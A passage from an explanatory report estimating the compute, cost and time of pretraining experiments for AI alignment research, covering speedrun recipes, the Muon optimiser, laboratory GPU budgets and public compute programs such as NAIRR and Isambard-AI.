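The goal of Karpathy's nanochat is to beat a test score instead of reaching a target loss. The score to beat is the largest GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI trained that model in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy beat its score with 3.04 hours of training for about $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). That is $24 an hour for the server, the same as the reference price. By March the record was 2.02 hours. A machine-written training log from June, *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), lists a time of 1.65 hours, which is plausible, though the log is weak evidence.

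| Recipe | Target | Time on eight H100s (reported) | H100-hours (calculated here) | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c, 124M parameters, 2024 | loss of about 3.28 | 45 minutes | 6.0 | $18 |
| Speedrun, early 2025 | loss of 3.28 | 3 minutes | 0.40 | $1.20 |
| Speedrun, March 2026 | loss of 3.28 | 86 seconds | 0.19 | $0.57 |
| Speedrun, before Brunborg's record | loss of 3.28 | 39.9 seconds | 0.09 | $0.27 |
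| Speedrun, October 2026 | loss of 3.28 | 6.7 seconds | 0.015 | $0.04 |
| llm.c, 1.5B parameters, 2024 | match the largest GPT-2 | 24 hours | 192 | $576 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | CORE of 0.2565 | 3.04 hours | 24 | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | CORE of 0.2565 | 2.02 hours | 16 | $48 |

The speedrun times exclude preparation. In early 2025, compiling the program for the first time took about 5 minutes, which costs $2 on this server, more than the training itself. A team that does many runs in one session pays most of this only once.

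### Where the speed comes from

Between May 2024 and early 2025, the speedrun's training time fell by a factor of 15, and the number of tokens fell almost as much, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. The newer program processes text only about 10% faster than llm.c, so nearly all the speedup comes from the model learning more per token. Faster arithmetic and attention also saved time, but additions to the model probably offset most of that saving. The worked example below shows how much this matters for experiments on training data.

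Models can learn more per token from better text. Nanochat allows changes to the training data, which the speedrun's rules forbid. When Karpathy switched nanochat to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, the record training time fell 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The two previous records had each saved about 5%. Researchers running an alignment study can build both the ordinary and the altered corpus from a better dataset, but they can't pick whichever text trains a model fastest if the text is what they're testing.

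The best-known product of the contest is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the step for each parameter separately, according to the recent size of its gradients. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average, G, of the matrix's gradients. The singular value decomposition of G is USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains their strengths. Muon's update is approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength. A few strong directions usually dominate the gradient, so this probably helps training make progress along the weaker ones too.

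Factoring every matrix at every step would be far too slow. Muon divides G by its overall size to get X, and then repeats one calculation five times:

**X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X**

This has the same effect on each strength s in S as replacing it with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Five rounds take a strong direction and a weak one to the same place:

- 1 → 0.70 → 1.11 → 0.72 → 1.09 → 0.70
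- 0.01 → 0.03 → 0.12 → 0.40 → 1.09 → 0.70

The strengths end up between about 0.68 and 1.13 rather than at exactly 1, which Jordan's group found close enough. The group chose coefficients that raise small strengths quickly, so five rounds are enough. According to the documentation, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much per token as one trained with Adam, and each step takes less than 2% longer. Introducing Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

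Changes to the architecture saved more time. One record in October 2024 cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes with several changes, including a simpler activation function and a step that normalises the vectors that attention uses to match tokens. Another cut it from 10.8 to 8.2 minutes, mainly by adding shortcuts that carry the original token embeddings directly to later layers. In January 2026, a table of extra embeddings for pairs of neighbouring tokens saved 5%, a large gain by that stage.

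Lower-precision arithmetic helps because numbers with fewer bits are faster to multiply and take less memory traffic to move. Storing activations in 16 bits saved about 5% in 2024. Later record runs used 8 bits for progressively more of the model. The largest of these steps, which also shrank part of the attention layers, cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds.

The last big source of speed is the attention kernel, the routine that compares tokens. In November 2024 a contestant adopted FlexAttention, a tool that can skip whole blocks of comparisons. The model could then process many documents packed into a sequence of about 64,000 tokens, comparing each token only with nearby text in its own document. This cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that FlashAttention 3, a faster kernel adopted in 2025, saved only about 3 seconds.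 The post's estimates add up to 28 seconds saved, 19 from changes to the model and its training and 9 from engineering.

Most of the speedup came from borrowed ideas. METR sorted the 77 records by where the idea came from and found that techniques taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, while ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. This helps small teams, since much of the gain comes from standard techniques that are easy to find elsewhere.

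### Whether Muon's advantage holds up

A new optimiser can look good because its inventors tuned it and left the old one at its defaults. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) checked for this by tuning each optimiser separately at several model sizes. Muon and similar optimisers still beat a well-tuned AdamW, but their speed-up shrank from about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) is more favourable to Muon. It tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that Muon uses data more efficiently than AdamW when batches are very large, which helps teams that want to spread training over many chips.

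Jordan's project includes its own test at 1.5 billion parameters, in which the October 2024 recipe matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, for $233 instead of llm.c's $576. The two runs differ in optimiser, architecture and settings, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving comes from Muon. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, have since adopted Muon, presumably for good reasons, but their adoption doesn't show how large the gain is.

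Rankings between close variants are even less stable. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) compares four versions of Muon, each tuned separately. With GPT-2 small, the version called MONA was clearly the worst, with a loss of 3.221 compared with 3.194 to 3.200 for the others. With a 600-million-parameter model, it came second, almost level with the best. Standard Muon beat a version with a different form of momentum at the smallest size but lost to it at both larger sizes. The larger models had only one run each, but MONA's change of position is hard to attribute to noise because losses at the smallest size varied by only 0.0005 to 0.001 between seeds.

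Alignment researchers can still use Muon, since both arms of an experiment would use the same optimiser. If its benefit is smaller at a billion parameters, the experiment takes a little more compute. Whether the effect of the data persists at larger sizes is a separate and much more important question.

### Repeating the toxicity comparison

None of the four lines of alignment work used any of these recipes. Korbak's study predates them, and the others trained much larger models with other software. But the toxicity experiment would suit these recipes well. A team could repeat it with only two objectives, ordinary training and conditional training, using five seeds of each and the original 3.32 billion tokens per run.

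| Recipe for the ten runs (estimated here) | Tokens per run | H100-hours per run | Cost of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's code | 3.32B | 3.8 | $114 |
| llm.c | 3.32B | 2.0 | $60 |
| Speedrun of early 2025, same tokens | 3.32B | 1.8 | $55 |
| Speedrun of early 2025, stopped at a loss of 3.28 | 0.73B | 0.4 | $12 |

For the same number of tokens, the speedrun recipe is only $5 cheaper than llm.c. It would produce a better model for the money, but it saves a lot only if the team also trains on a fifth as much text. So llm.c is the sensible choice here, since it trains the plain GPT-2 architecture that Korbak used.

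Conditional training requires hardly any new code, because most of the method consists of adding "good" and "bad" markers to the training text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and llm.c rounds the embedding table up to 50,304 to suit the hardware, so the markers can use the spare entries. With one marker per sentence of about 25 tokens, the text becomes 4% longer. The team has to decide whether both arms should see the same amount of real text or the same total number of tokens, but this choice has little effect on cost.

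The training text should still come from the Pile, as it did in the original study. FineWeb's makers filtered out many adult websites, so an ordinary model trained on it would probably be less toxic, and the benefit of conditional training would look smaller.

| Step (estimated here) | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the corpus once with Detoxify | 3.3B | 1.3 | $4 |
| Learning-rate tuning, four runs per objective | 26.6B | 15.9 | $48 |
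| Main runs, five per objective | 33.2B | 19.9 | $60 |
| Generating and scoring 4,096 passages per model | 5M | 1 (a guess) | $3 |
| Finetuning each model once on GLUE | up to 7.3B | 4.4 | $13 |
| Total | | 42.5 | $128 |

Training would take about four and a half hours on the server. A budget of $250 to $400 is safer, since it allows for some failed launches and time spent checking results.

Five seeds are more than necessary to test the main result. With five runs per arm, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level when it is at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds. A guess of 0.003 for that deviation is probably high, and the original drop in toxicity of 0.013 is more than four times that. The extra seeds are more useful for testing small effects, such as whether conditional training lowers the GLUE average, where the original models differed by less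 than a point.

The team could also learn more from each seed by pairing the runs. In the Muon comparison, all the optimisers had the same starting parameters and data order within each seed, so differences between them were less likely to be due to chance. Exact pairing isn't possible when one arm has extra tokens in its text, but both arms can at least start from the same random parameters and train on the documents in the same order.

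### Problems with speed-tuned recipes

Contributors have spent years fitting the speedrun recipe to one corpus. Two prolific contributors told METR (2026) that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At that rate, cutting the training time from 214 seconds in January 2025 to 86 in March 2026 took roughly 1,500 hours. AI agents now do some of the tuning. Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200-hours, or $42,000 of computing at the H100 price, to reduce the count by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

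Some records are fitted to specific details of the benchmark. One in 2026 saved half a second by lowering the maximum number of documents in a batch to match FineWeb. A filter that removes long documents could push batches over that limit, because more of the remaining, shorter documents fit in each one. This could easily happen, since the documents flagged by the Deep Ignorance blocklist were about twice as long as average. Another record excludes impossible continuations when measuring validation loss, which helps reach the target but doesn't improve what the model learns.

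More generally, settings tuned on ordinary text may favour the control. The altered corpus might need a different learning rate, and the team would then report a loss of ability caused by the tuning rather than the data. This would be a serious problem for the small differences in benchmark scores that alignment studies often report, but tuning is much less likely to explain a 13-fold drop in toxicity.

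Retuning both arms, with the same number of trials for each, deals with most of this. It's also cheap for models of this size, as the $48 in the worked example shows. There is some reason to expect little retuning, since the BERT settings of Izsak and colleagues carried over to French, and nanochat got faster with a new dataset. But a team still has to check, because those cases replaced one general corpus with another, and an alignment corpus may have markers or a large share of synthetic text.

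Stopping after a fixed number of tokens is also better than stopping at a fixed loss. If one corpus is less similar to FineWeb, the model trained on it needs more steps to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text. It then gets more training than the control, and any difference in behaviour could come from the extra training. With a fixed number of tokens, the loss becomes one of the results, but most of the speedrun's advantage disappears, as the table above shows.

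Short runs also include few documents on any rare subject, which retuning can't fix. If one document in 10,000 is about some dangerous subject and documents average 1,000 tokens, 0.73 billion tokens of training data include 73 documents about it. llm.c's 10 billion tokens include 1,000, and a run the length of Deep Ignorance includes 55,000. Brunborg cites several studies showing that models learn little from facts that appear only a few times in their training data, and reports results that illustrate this. On passages such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, which appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens behind the hints, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, no better than on average text. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19.

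Training for longer helps, and so does adding extra copies of the rare documents to the control's corpus. Adding copies takes little extra compute but changes the question, since the control no longer represents a model trained on natural text. These models are best used to study properties that appear throughout the corpus, such as toxicity, which can be scored in every sentence. They are a poor fit for studying detailed knowledge of biology, which doesn't appear throughout the corpus, and more tokens wouldn't be enough for a model with 124 million parameters to learn it. ClassicLarry (2026), who helps maintain the speedrun code, tested the model from one record run on 1,000 HellaSwag questions with four options each, and it got 32.5% right.

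The models' unusual architectures don't work with standard evaluation tools, which require a common format and don't support pair embeddings, shortcuts between distant layers or attention windows that change size during training. Researchers have to write the missing code themselves, and mistakes in it can be hard to spot. METR describes an attention window setting that the compiled program silently ignored for months, until an AI agent called Station noticed. In an alignment study, a similar bug in the evaluation code could be mistaken for a real result.

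A plain architecture avoids this. The nanoGPT program can load OpenAI's original GPT-2 parameters, so models trained with it have the same structure and convert easily to standard formats. flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* falls between nanoGPT and the speedrun. It rearranges the speedrun's components and is meant to give stronger but still ordinary baselines.

### Larger models on the same server

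Many alignment questions can only be studied in a model that can hold a conversation. Of the three projects, nanochat is the most useful for these questions because it covers the whole process, from pretraining through instruction tuning to a chat window. Ten pretraining runs, five seeds for each of two corpora, would cost about $480 to $730 at its 2026 speeds. This would be a cheap way to test whether an effect of pretraining data lasts through instruction tuning, which Korbak's study couldn't test. The models would still be weak by current standards, and a model with a CORE score just above that of the largest GPT-2 might not give sensible answers to questions about how an AI should behave.

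One server with newer chips can train a considerably better model. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes training one alone, in the evenings, with code inspired by nanochat. The model has twice as many parameters as SafeLM (3.8 billion) and was trained on about a ninth as many tokens (65 billion). The run took 43 hours on eight B200s.

That is $2.90 per B200-hour. At EconoTimes' rate of $9.52, the run would cost $3,300. The standard estimate for the same run on H100s is 1,050 hours, or $3,100. Comparing two corpora takes two runs, so it would cost between $2,000 and $6,600, depending mostly on the hourly price of the chips.

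## Billion-parameter models on a laboratory's own GPUs

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines their institution owned. For them, the main constraint on a training run is the number of weeks it ties up those machines.

### What academic groups have

Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered the survey in April 2024, and about 60% of them were PhD students. The sample is small and may not be typical, because the team recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. Most respondents could use between one and eight GPUs. A typical respondent could use four for days at a time, and better-equipped ones could use four for weeks. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory), the A6000 (48 gigabytes) and the A100 (80 gigabytes),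 while only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines. Only 17% reported pretraining experiments with models under a billion parameters.

Later studies suggest that the number of GPUs has changed little. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from 2022 to 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors. For 46% of the papers they could check, the actual number of GPUs was higher than the paper stated, often because of experiments left out of the paper.

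The chips themselves have become much faster. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, recorded the largest GPU setup named in each paper at three language-research conferences. The median peak speed of these setups rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to that of four A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a count used nine or more GPUs. These figures include papers from companies and leave out the many papers that don't describe their hardware, so a typical university project may have less.

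Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts mentions of chips in research papers. It projects that the A100 will still be the most mentioned in 2026, but mentions of the H100 and H200 have more than doubled in a year. Four or eight A100s or H100s is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a well-equipped group has today. Poorer departments may be falling further behind. In the latest year of US data cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), research spending by PhD-granting computing departments grew 60% at the 90th percentile, to $45.5 million, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th.

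### Projecting weeks of training from a few steps

Khandelwal's group also estimated how long such hardware would take to pretrain nine well-known models, including five sizes of Pythia. They didn't train any of them to the end. For each model and machine, they did the following:

1. Double the batch on each GPU until it runs out of memory, and keep the largest size that fits.
2. After a warm-up, time three forward and backward passes and three parameter updates on random data.
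3. Work out the time for a full training step. Pythia uses batches of 1,024 sequences, so four GPUs that fit 16 sequences each need 16 passes and one update.
4. Multiply by the 143,000 steps in the original recipe.

Training Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model is projected to take 18 days on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days. The original run took three days on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days.

The projection is almost certainly too optimistic. In the paper, the run takes 1.9 × 10^21 operations and an A100 peaks at 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. At those figures, the run would take 71 GPU-days with the chips always at peak speed, so the projected 72 would require nearly perfect utilisation. The projection of 109 days on two RTX 3090 gaming cards is impossible on the same figures, because the cards would need 155 days even at peak speed.

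Khandelwal and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch, but they warn that actual runs may have extra overhead. The 1-billion-parameter run by Elgaar and Amiri took 5,700 A100-hours, or 238 GPU-days, more than three times the projection. The projected times are best treated as a lower limit. Comparisons between settings on the same machine are probably more reliable, because a timing error would affect both settings.

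### Saving time and saving memory

The benchmark separates methods that only make training faster from methods that free up memory at some cost in speed. Khandelwal and colleagues call the faster-training methods a "free lunch", because they speed up training at no cost to the user:

- **Compiled code.** A compiler merges many small operations into a few larger ones, so the GPU spends less time starting them and moving intermediate results.
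- **Fused attention kernels.** A routine such as FlashAttention compares tokens block by block and never writes the full table of comparisons to memory.
- **Lower-precision arithmetic.** When multiplying 32-bit numbers, the GPU ignores the last 13 bits of each but still adds up the results at full precision.

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its weights. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that the AdamW optimiser keeps. Even without activations, a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 27 gigabytes, which is more than an RTX 3090 has.

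Sharding divides this data among the GPUs so that they don't all store the same copy. With four GPUs, the memory works out as follows:

| What the four GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU, without activations (estimated here) | Extra communication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 GB | none |
| Optimiser data, including the precise weights | 12 GB | none |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 9 GB | some, if a batch takes several passes |
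| Optimiser data, gradients and weights | 7 GB | each GPU has to fetch the weights of every layer as it needs them |

Offloading moves some of the data to the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower for the GPU to access. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the optimiser data takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it to the GPU and back takes about 0.6 seconds over a 64-gigabyte-per-second link. This happens once per update and adds little to the time for each one, since a single RTX 4090 needs about 40 seconds to process a batch of 500,000 tokens. Offloading the weights slows training more because the GPU needs them on every pass.

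Activation checkpointing, which Deep Ignorance used, also saves memory by repeating some of the computation.

These methods sometimes make training faster, because the freed memory leaves room for larger batches. In the best case, they cut training time by 71% compared with the free-lunch methods alone. But on a single GPU, they always slowed Pythia down. With several GPUs, the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, and the median was slower than using no memory-saving methods. Testing the combinations takes about two hours on the full machine, which is well worth doing before a run of several weeks.

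A model with 1.7 billion parameters would probably train fastest if the GPUs split only the optimiser data between them, with no offloading or checkpointing. This was the fastest setup for Pythia's 1- and 2.8-billion-parameter models on four or eight A100s or H100s. It had to run without compilation, an otherwise easy speedup, because the sharding software didn't work with compiled code.

### Getting more from gaming cards

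Well-written software can narrow the gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a training program for machines with a few consumer GPUs. Recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other, so data passing between them goes through main memory. The program therefore keeps the weights there and moves data with the GPUs' dedicated copying hardware. The copying method alone raised the speed from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second for a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s.

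Four of these cards process 52,000 tokens per second when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic, at 75% utilisation. In 8-bit arithmetic, they process 71,000. The 8-bit model's loss stayed close to the 16-bit model's over 10 billion tokens, but the longest run covered only 30 billion. Schultheis and Alistarh note that low precision sometimes works in short runs and then fails in longer ones, so an 8-bit run of 600 billion tokens would be risky.

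Offloading can also let one GPU train very large models. *MegaTrain* (2026) trains models of up to 120 billion parameters using one H200 and 1.5 terabytes of main memory. On a GH200, it sustains over 250 trillion operations per second with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, pretraining the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take nearly 16 years. Continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens, as in the low-compute version of Tice's experiment, would take 9 days. So offloading is useful for short training stages on large models but doesn't make pretraining them practical.

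### Buying hardware or waiting

The title *$100K or 100 Days* refers to a choice between two ways to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Four H100s cost $130,000 and are projected to take 8 days, while two RTX 3090s cost $4,000 and take over 100 days. The table below uses the paper's September 2024 prices and its assumption that hardware lasts five years.

| Machine | Price in 2024 (reported) | Days to train Pythia-1B (reported projection) | Hardware cost per run (calculated here) |
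|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 | $240 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 | $350 |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 | $530 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 | $840 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 | $570 |
| 8 A100s | $160,000 | 9 | $790 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 | $550 |

H100s outperform A100s at every budget large enough for either. Gaming cards look cheapest per run, but their projected times are impossible to achieve. The cost per run also leaves out electricity and assumes the machine is in use for the whole five years, which few groups manage.

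Since then, gaming cards have become much more expensive. TechSpot reports that the RTX 5090, which launched at $2,000, cost well over $4,000 in August 2026 because of a memory shortage. By November the card was hard to find anywhere near its launch price, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. The price of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, rose from about $7,600 to $16,000.

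H100 prices have barely changed since 2024. IntuitionLabs cites price guides that put one at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026, compared with $30,000 in 2024. SabrePC's *NVIDIA HGX Solutions* lists servers with eight of the newer H200s from about $253,000. Servers with eight B200s cost far more, at €551,000 to €773,000 before tax on Servermall's *NVIDIA B200 GPU Servers* page. Buying cheap cards and waiting now saves a group less than it would have in 2024.

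Whether to buy depends on how much the group will train. If renting eight H100s costs $24 an hour, a $253,000 server pays for itself after about 10,500 hours, or 14 months of constant use. That is enough time for 16 to 18 runs the size of SafeLM. This estimate excludes the costs of electricity, cooling and maintenance. A group planning only one comparison of two models is better off renting, if it has the $28,000 to $32,000 needed.

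### How long one arm takes

One arm of the Carnegie Mellon study is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on one version of the corpus for 600 billion tokens. Training it takes 3.4 times as much computation as training Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The lower limits in the table below are the benchmark's times multiplied by 3.4.

The other estimates come from real training speeds. The H100 estimates use the 4,608 to 5,376 hours reported by Sam and colleagues. The A100 estimates scale up the 192 GPU-days of the original Pythia run, and the RTX 4090 estimates use speeds measured with LLMQ.

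| GPUs (all times estimated here) | 600B tokens, lower limit | 600B tokens, at real speeds | 100B tokens, at real speeds | 34B tokens, at real speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s | 9 weeks | 23 weeks | 27 days | 9 days |
| 8 A100s | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 14 days | 5 days |
| 4 H100s | 4 weeks | 7–8 weeks | 8–9 days | 3 days |
| 8 H100s | 2 weeks | 3.5–4 weeks | 4–5 days | 1.5 days |
| 4 RTX 4090s, 16-bit | not timed | 22 weeks | 25 days | 9 days |
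| 4 RTX 4090s, 8-bit | not timed | 16 weeks | 18 days | 6 days |

At 600 billion tokens, a comparison of two arms takes seven to eight weeks on eight H100s, and most of a year on four A100s. Few of the researchers in the 2024 survey could keep their GPUs for that long. A run can stop and resume from a saved checkpoint, but each stop may mean another wait in the queue. One professor's college had only four RTX 3090s, which would need 47 weeks to train a single arm even at 75% of their peak speed.

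Training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so cutting the token count to 100 billion saves five-sixths of the time. Manifund's proposal budgets for runs of this length. Cutting it to 34 billion, or 20 tokens per parameter, saves 94% and is still close to the compute-optimal ratio from scaling laws.

The shorter runs produce weaker models. They suit studies of refusals or toxicity better than studies of detailed knowledge, for which even the full-length SafeLM may be too weak. Nobody has shown that the Carnegie Mellon results hold at 100 billion tokens, and an effect that depends on the total amount of safety data could shrink with shorter training.

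For most groups, the best use of the saved time is probably to repeat the experiment. Six runs of 100 billion tokens take as long as one run of 600 billion, so a laboratory with eight H100s could train models with three random seeds on each of two corpora in about four weeks.

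## Public compute programs: the NAIRR pilot, Isambard-AI and others

Researchers who can't buy or rent enough GPUs can apply to use public supercomputers for free. Most of these programs award GPU-hours rather than money. A team submits a short proposal and, if the proposal is accepted, has a few months to use its hours on a shared machine. Tice's group trained its 6.9-billion-parameter models this way, on Isambard-AI in Bristol.

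### The American pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to government-funded supercomputers and to services donated by companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, describes the pilot as part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, the founding partners included 14 federal agencies and 26 companies and non-profits. EleutherAI, which led the Deep Ignorance project, is now a partner.

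The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and GovExec (2026) reports that it is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users.

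The $35 million award won't pay for GPUs, because it covers operations and management but not research or equipment, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call for bids. New hardware has to come from elsewhere, such as the $100 million program of state and regional hubs that NSF announced in August. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023, and again in 2025, to establish NAIRR in law. Without such a law, the program depends on NSF's yearly budget decisions.

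NSF reports that over 800 research projects have been supported since 2024. Bruch gives a total of about 900 research teams and educators, which is consistent with NSF's figure because it also counts people who used the resource for teaching.

### Applying to NAIRR

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules as of January 2026. A project must have an AI component, and everyone who uses the machines must work through an eligible US-based organisation. Most machines don't require US citizenship. Universities and non-profits of any size can apply, and some companies may be eligible. Teams must make their research products openly available, which could be awkward for a study that assembles a dataset of hazardous biology.

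There are four types of award:

- Research awards suit most projects and last up to 12 months. The proposal is limited to three pages, and at least two reviewers read it.
- Start-Up awards last up to three months on one machine and are meant for testing code and measuring its speed. Applicants fill in an online form and can add a one-page document.
- Classroom awards are for courses and training.
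- Deep Partnerships pair a research team with a company that wants to collaborate on the project.

A Start-Up application takes up to two weeks to review. Research applicants get a decision within three months, and getting onto the machine takes another one to three weeks. Proposals submitted by the 15th of a month were originally meant to get a decision by the end of that month, according to *NAIRR Program*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page about the 2024 call.

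Alignment research was more central to the NAIRR pilot when it began. The first call, described in *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed work on making models follow societal values and safety guarantees. The first 35 projects included investigations of language model safety and security, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. By 2026 the focus areas were mostly about using AI for science. One still covers AI methods that improve "interpretability, security and trust", and another covers open models and datasets, so an alignment pretraining study would fit, but less obviously than before.

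### What a NAIRR award could fund

NAIRR awards have no standard size. Applicants justify the hours they request, and a committee matches each successful project to a machine. The committee can reduce the request or move the project to different hardware.

The size of the machines gives a rough idea of the average. Dahan and colleagues list five government-funded systems with 1,360 H100s between them, including 1,064 in GH200 chips. Used without a break, they would supply 11.9 million H100-hours per year. About 900 teams in two and a half years is 360 per year, so an even split would give each team

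11.9 million ÷ 360 = 33,000 H100-hours

The true average must be much lower because these machines also serve other programs. If NAIRR projects received 10% to 30% of the time, which is a guess, the average would be 3,300 to 9,900 H100-hours. NAIRR also has older chips and some commercial cloud time. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) reports that the cloud company Voltage Park pledged a million H100-hours, or about 1,100 per team.

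An award in that range would cover all of Korbak's study, which needs 400 to 1,900 H100-hours. It might cover one or two models the size of SafeLM, at about 5,000 H100-hours each. It wouldn't be enough for one 6.9-billion-parameter run, which takes 15,632 H100-hours.

A team can ask for more, and two runs of that size use little of a larger machine's capacity. They take 31,264 H100-hours, or just under three days on all 456 H100s of DeltaAI at the University of Illinois. It is harder to convince reviewers that the team can manage a run on that scale.

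A worked example from Dahan and colleagues shows how small Korbak's study is by these standards. The request is for a course of 150 students, with 20 hours per student on half of an A100. That is 3,000 hours, or 1,500 whole A100-hours, slightly more than the lower estimate for all of Korbak's training and tuning. Applicants also need to check the units, because the machine in this example charges 32 service units per hour and the 3,000 hours therefore appear on the form as 96,000.

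Anthropic and OpenAI both donate access to their models through NAIRR, and a team could use those models to label documents or write synthetic ones.

### Isambard-AI and the British routes

Isambard-AI, the main machine in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 GH200 chips, so it can supply up to 47.7 million GPU-hours per year. The full machine could supply the 20,000 GPU-hours for one of Tice's models in less than four hours.

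In October 2026, Zenith, a new supercomputer at Cambridge built with AMD, replaced Dawn on the list of available systems, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI, the public funding body that handles applications, has offered several ways to apply.

**Gateway** awards provide up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50% of its original award, for a maximum of 15,000. Universities, businesses, charities and other non-profits can all apply. The lead applicant must have a contract with the applying organisation that lasts longer than the project, so independent researchers without such a contract can't apply.

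UKRI estimates that successful applicants get access about a month after applying. Staff sort applications into three tiers every two weeks. If there isn't enough compute time for every application in the top tier, UKRI chooses among them partly at random, giving priority to people new to AIRR. Unsuccessful applications aren't carried over to the next round.

Only small and medium-sized organisations can get Rapid Access awards, which provide up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months. The government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes the awards' purpose as developing AI products before they go on sale, which rules out most alignment research.

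Innovator awards provided 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. The deadline was 16 January 2026, and UKRI (2025) gave start dates between 16 February and 13 March, so the wait from deadline to start was one to two months. The total budget was 2 million GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, which is enough for 13 awards of the largest size or 40 of the smallest. Each applicant also had to review about five competing proposals.

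**AI Open Access** awards were much larger, at 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months, from a total of up to 8 million GPU-hours. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* links the call to AI for science priorities, such as materials, nuclear fusion and medical research. The call closed on 17 July 2026, according to govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages.

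By November 2026, the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed guidance only for Gateway and Rapid Access. Of these, a university group with a new idea for an alignment study could use only Gateway, which has a limit of 10,000 hours.

For non-academic organisations doing feasibility studies or industrial research, the donated compute can make up at most 70% of the project's eligible costs if the organisation is small and 50% if it is large. If UKRI valued 10,000 GPU-hours at the reference price of $30,000, a small non-profit would have to contribute at least $12,900. One month of a researcher's pay would cover that, provided UKRI accepts salaries as a project cost.

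### Pretraining studies on Isambard-AI

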